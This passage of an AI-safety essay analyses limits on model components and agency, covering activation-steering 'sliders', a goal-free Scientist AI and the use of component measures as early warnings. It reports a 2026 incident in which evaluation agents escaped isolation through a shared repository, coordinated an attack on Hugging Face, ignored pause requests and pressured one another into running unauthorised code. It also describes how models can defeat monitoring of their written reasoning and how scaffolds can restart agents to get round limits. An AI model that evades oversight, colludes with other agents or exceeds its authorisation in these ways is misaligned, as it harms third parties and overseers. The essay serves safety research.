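In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some found a way to leave messages in a software repository they all shared. About 1,200 agents communicated this way, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation would score them.

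METR found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise concludes that pooling work and computing power took the agents well beyond what any one of them might have achieved. The shared messages also preserved discoveries, so an agent could continue work that another had begun.

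A component bound tested on one isolated agent may therefore be tested on the wrong system. An evaluator could correctly find that a single run retains nothing after it ends, while the group still keeps a plan going for days. This is again the problem of where to draw the system's boundary, but here the agents extended the boundary themselves, and nobody had designed a scaffold to connect them. The argument that a system is safe because of its setting has a similar weakness. It applies to Stockfish, which can't leave the chessboard, but may not apply to these agents, which could reason about the computers that confined them.

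The model mainly responsible for the incident was a highly capable internal one, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and its agents found previously unknown flaws in real systems. The incident therefore doesn't show that many weak agents together are dangerous. Under the product form, it is like multiplying several large numbers. To learn whether having more agents can make up for weak components, someone would have to give weaker models the same shared channel and compare the results.

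The 700 agents also did less than 700 times the work of one. OpenAI reports that they sometimes got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. The finer details are uncertain because METR had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. But OpenAI and METR agree that the group achieved more than its members could have separately.

### Limits on agency

The published proposal closest to a component bound comes from Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*. They want regulators to limit how agentic a system is, independently of how intelligent it is, and they measure agency along three dimensions:

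- **Preference rigidity** is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding across tasks.
- **Independent operation** is how far it can proceed without human oversight, by making reasonable assumptions instead of asking.
- **Goal persistence** is how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, by changing its strategy when one fails.

Rigidity and persistence describe how firmly a system holds its preferences and goals, so they are close to counterfactual goal robustness. Independent operation isn't one of the three components, and the proposal doesn't address world model or search.

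#### How an agency slider would work

Boddy and Joseph borrow their method from a dashboard by Yida Chen and colleagues, which reads and adjusts a language model's internal picture of its user's age, gender, education and social status. They propose similar "sliders" for agency. For persistence, a developer would do the following:

1. Train linear probes on the model's activations in multi-step scenarios that involve persistence.
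2. Use one of them, the reader, to report how persistent the model currently is.
3. Use another, the control probe, to find a direction in the activations that makes the model more or less persistent.
4. While the model runs, add a multiple of that direction to its activations until the reader's score reaches the chosen target.

In symbols, the change at layer ℓ for dimension d is

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha_d\, v_{d,\ell}$$

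where h is the list of activations, v is the direction and α is the size of the push. The scale makes a push of size 1 shift the reader's score by one standard deviation on a set of calibration examples. The target lies between −1 and 1. The developer would choose the layers by testing where a push changes behaviour most, which partly answers the objection that a probe may read information the network doesn't use.

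Regulators could then require tests before release and set different limits for different industries. Boddy and Joseph suggest that agents in critical infrastructure should have low rigidity and little independence but high persistence, so that they are reliable. Insurers could charge more for highly agentic systems. For risks to society as a whole, regulators could set hard ceilings, which Boddy and Joseph compare to emission standards and thresholds for nuclear material. They acknowledge that the approach still needs empirical validation.

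#### Objections and replies

A given amount of persistence does more harm in a system that understands more and plans better, whereas a gram of a pollutant does about the same harm whichever car it comes from, so the comparison with emission standards is misleading in this respect. If ability is the product of the three strengths, doubling the strength of both the world model and search cuts the safe limit on the goal to a quarter. Boddy and Joseph themselves cite the view that misaligned systems become riskier as they become more capable, so the ceiling would have to come down with each better model. Regulators could revise it for each generation of models, but then they would also have to measure the capabilities that the proposal is meant to set aside.

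The unit is also a problem, because a standard deviation on a set of calibration examples measures how unusual a reading is among those examples, not how close it is to any harm. Insurance handles this better than a ceiling does, because an insurer doesn't need to know the danger threshold if past claims show how losses vary with the readings. But catastrophes are too rare for past claims to show this.

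An evaluator also couldn't take the reader's score as proof that the slider works. The controller pushes the activations until the score reaches its target, and it could do so by changing whatever the reader measures without changing what the system does. The developer would have to confirm the effect with behavioural tests that played no part in setting the slider. These tests would be needed even if Boddy and Joseph are right that control through activations is harder for a deceptive model to defeat than monitoring of its outputs.

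The July incident somewhat supports limits on persistence, since OpenAI lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among four patterns of misbehaviour that contributed to it. An agent that gave up after a reasonable effort would have had less reason to look for ways to cheat. But another of the four patterns was that agents adopted goals from one another, which low rigidity might have made worse. Dependence on approval doesn't guarantee human control either. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

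A scaffold can also restore a property that a slider removes. If a rule limited a model to 50 steps of persistence, an operator could restart it every 49 steps with the same goal and its notes. Regulators could apply the limit to the whole system, as Boddy and Joseph's phrase "LLM-based agents" suggests. But the pair's method relies on reading activations, and the restarting program has none. Regulators would need a behavioural test of the complete system, like those developers already use for capabilities.

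### A system without goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which proposes building a "Scientist AI" that isn't an agent. As Boddy and Joseph describe it, the system would explain the world from observations and never act to please people or fulfil ideals. It could help with scientific research and protect against misaligned agents, which other developers will probably keep building. For example, it might estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, so that a separate rule could block the action.

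This design sets the goal representation to zero and lets the world model become as strong as possible, so it relies on the goal being very close to zero. Under the product form, if the world model is 1,000 times as strong as a skilled human's and search is at the human level, any goal strength above 0.001 crosses the danger threshold. No test could show that a system stays below such a small value in every circumstance.

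The reply is that a builder can rely on the training procedure instead of a measurement. The strength of this reply depends on whether training can produce goals as a side effect. Hubinger and colleagues, writing about learned optimisers, worried that a network trained for one purpose might come to pursue another, so someone would have to show why the procedure for a Scientist AI avoids this.

A user could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to bring about some outcome, carries out that action and reports the result back. The user would supply the goal, and the Scientist AI would supply an excellent world model. So even a complete absence of goals in the system protects only against harmful goals that originate there, and restrictions on access would have to deal with misuse. That protection is still a substantial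 benefit, because it would remove the kind of harm that developers find hardest to test for.

Boddy and Joseph see limited agency as a way to keep some of the usefulness of agents while reducing the risks that motivate Scientist AI. This is a reasonable compromise if the limits work, but someone again has to decide how much agency is too much, and avoiding that decision is the main attraction of designing a system without goals.

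### Component bounds as a warning

Measuring a component could give early warning that a model's capabilities are about to rise, even if the measurement can't certify that the model is safe. The component only has to reliably tend to strengthen before capabilities rise. The warning can be useful even if harm is possible without the component.

Hanna and Ameisen, and separately Baherwani and colleagues, studied small tasks and found much of a mechanism in networks whose outputs gave little sign of it. This is some evidence that a component can develop before the capability it supports shows up in tests. To see whether this holds for dangerous capabilities, a developer could check saved copies of several past models for a rise in a component measure before the models started to pass the corresponding tests. The developer would also have to count how often the measure rose but the models didn't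 go on to pass.

A component measurement could also add to other evidence of safety. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and tests the whole system. If every harmless model and 5% of dangerous ones would pass the test, a pass lowers the probability of danger to 0.55%. The evaluator then adds a component bound that only half of harmless models satisfy, since many useful models have strong components. The effect of satisfying the bound depends on how many of the dangerous models that passed the first test also satisfy it.

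| Missed dangerous models that satisfy the bound | Probability of danger after both passes |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.22% |
| 50% | 0.55% |
| 80% | 0.88% |

In the last row, a pass on the second test raises the probability that the model is dangerous, because among models that passed the first test, dangerous ones pass the second more often than harmless ones do. This could happen if a fault such as poor elicitation makes a strong model look weak on both tests. The two tests should therefore be as different as possible. A behavioural test and a measurement of activations during ordinary use would be better than two sets of puzzles with the same prompt.

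The case against component bounds is that evaluators can usually test for the dangerous capability directly. For example, they can ask a model to break into well-defended computers in a simulation, as OpenAI did with Astra, without a theory of how much search a break-in requires. Capable models are also likely to exceed any modest limit once they can write out their reasoning and run code, so the models that stay within it would mainly be ones few people worry about. And a legal limit on a model's components would encourage developers to move those components into the scaffold, where the measurement would miss them.

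These objections are weakest for latent planning and the monitoring of written reasoning. The harm in that case is fairly specific, since the concern, as in Google's former Level 2, is that a model plans against its operators without leaving a trace. Substitution is also less of a problem, because a model that plans with notes, programs or other agents leaves records that a monitor can read. Xu and colleagues argue that if latent planning is shallow, a model should have to use text to plan hard schemes. Consistent with this, Thezvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, but that its performance on hard tasks then suffers.

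Such a bound would be only as reliable as the monitoring around it. A model might spread a plan over many tokens of innocent-looking text, and someone has to read every channel the system can write to. The agents in the July incident exchanged plans in messages that people could read, but OpenAI uncovered the activity only after a security alert on 19 July, 11 days after the agents set up the message board.
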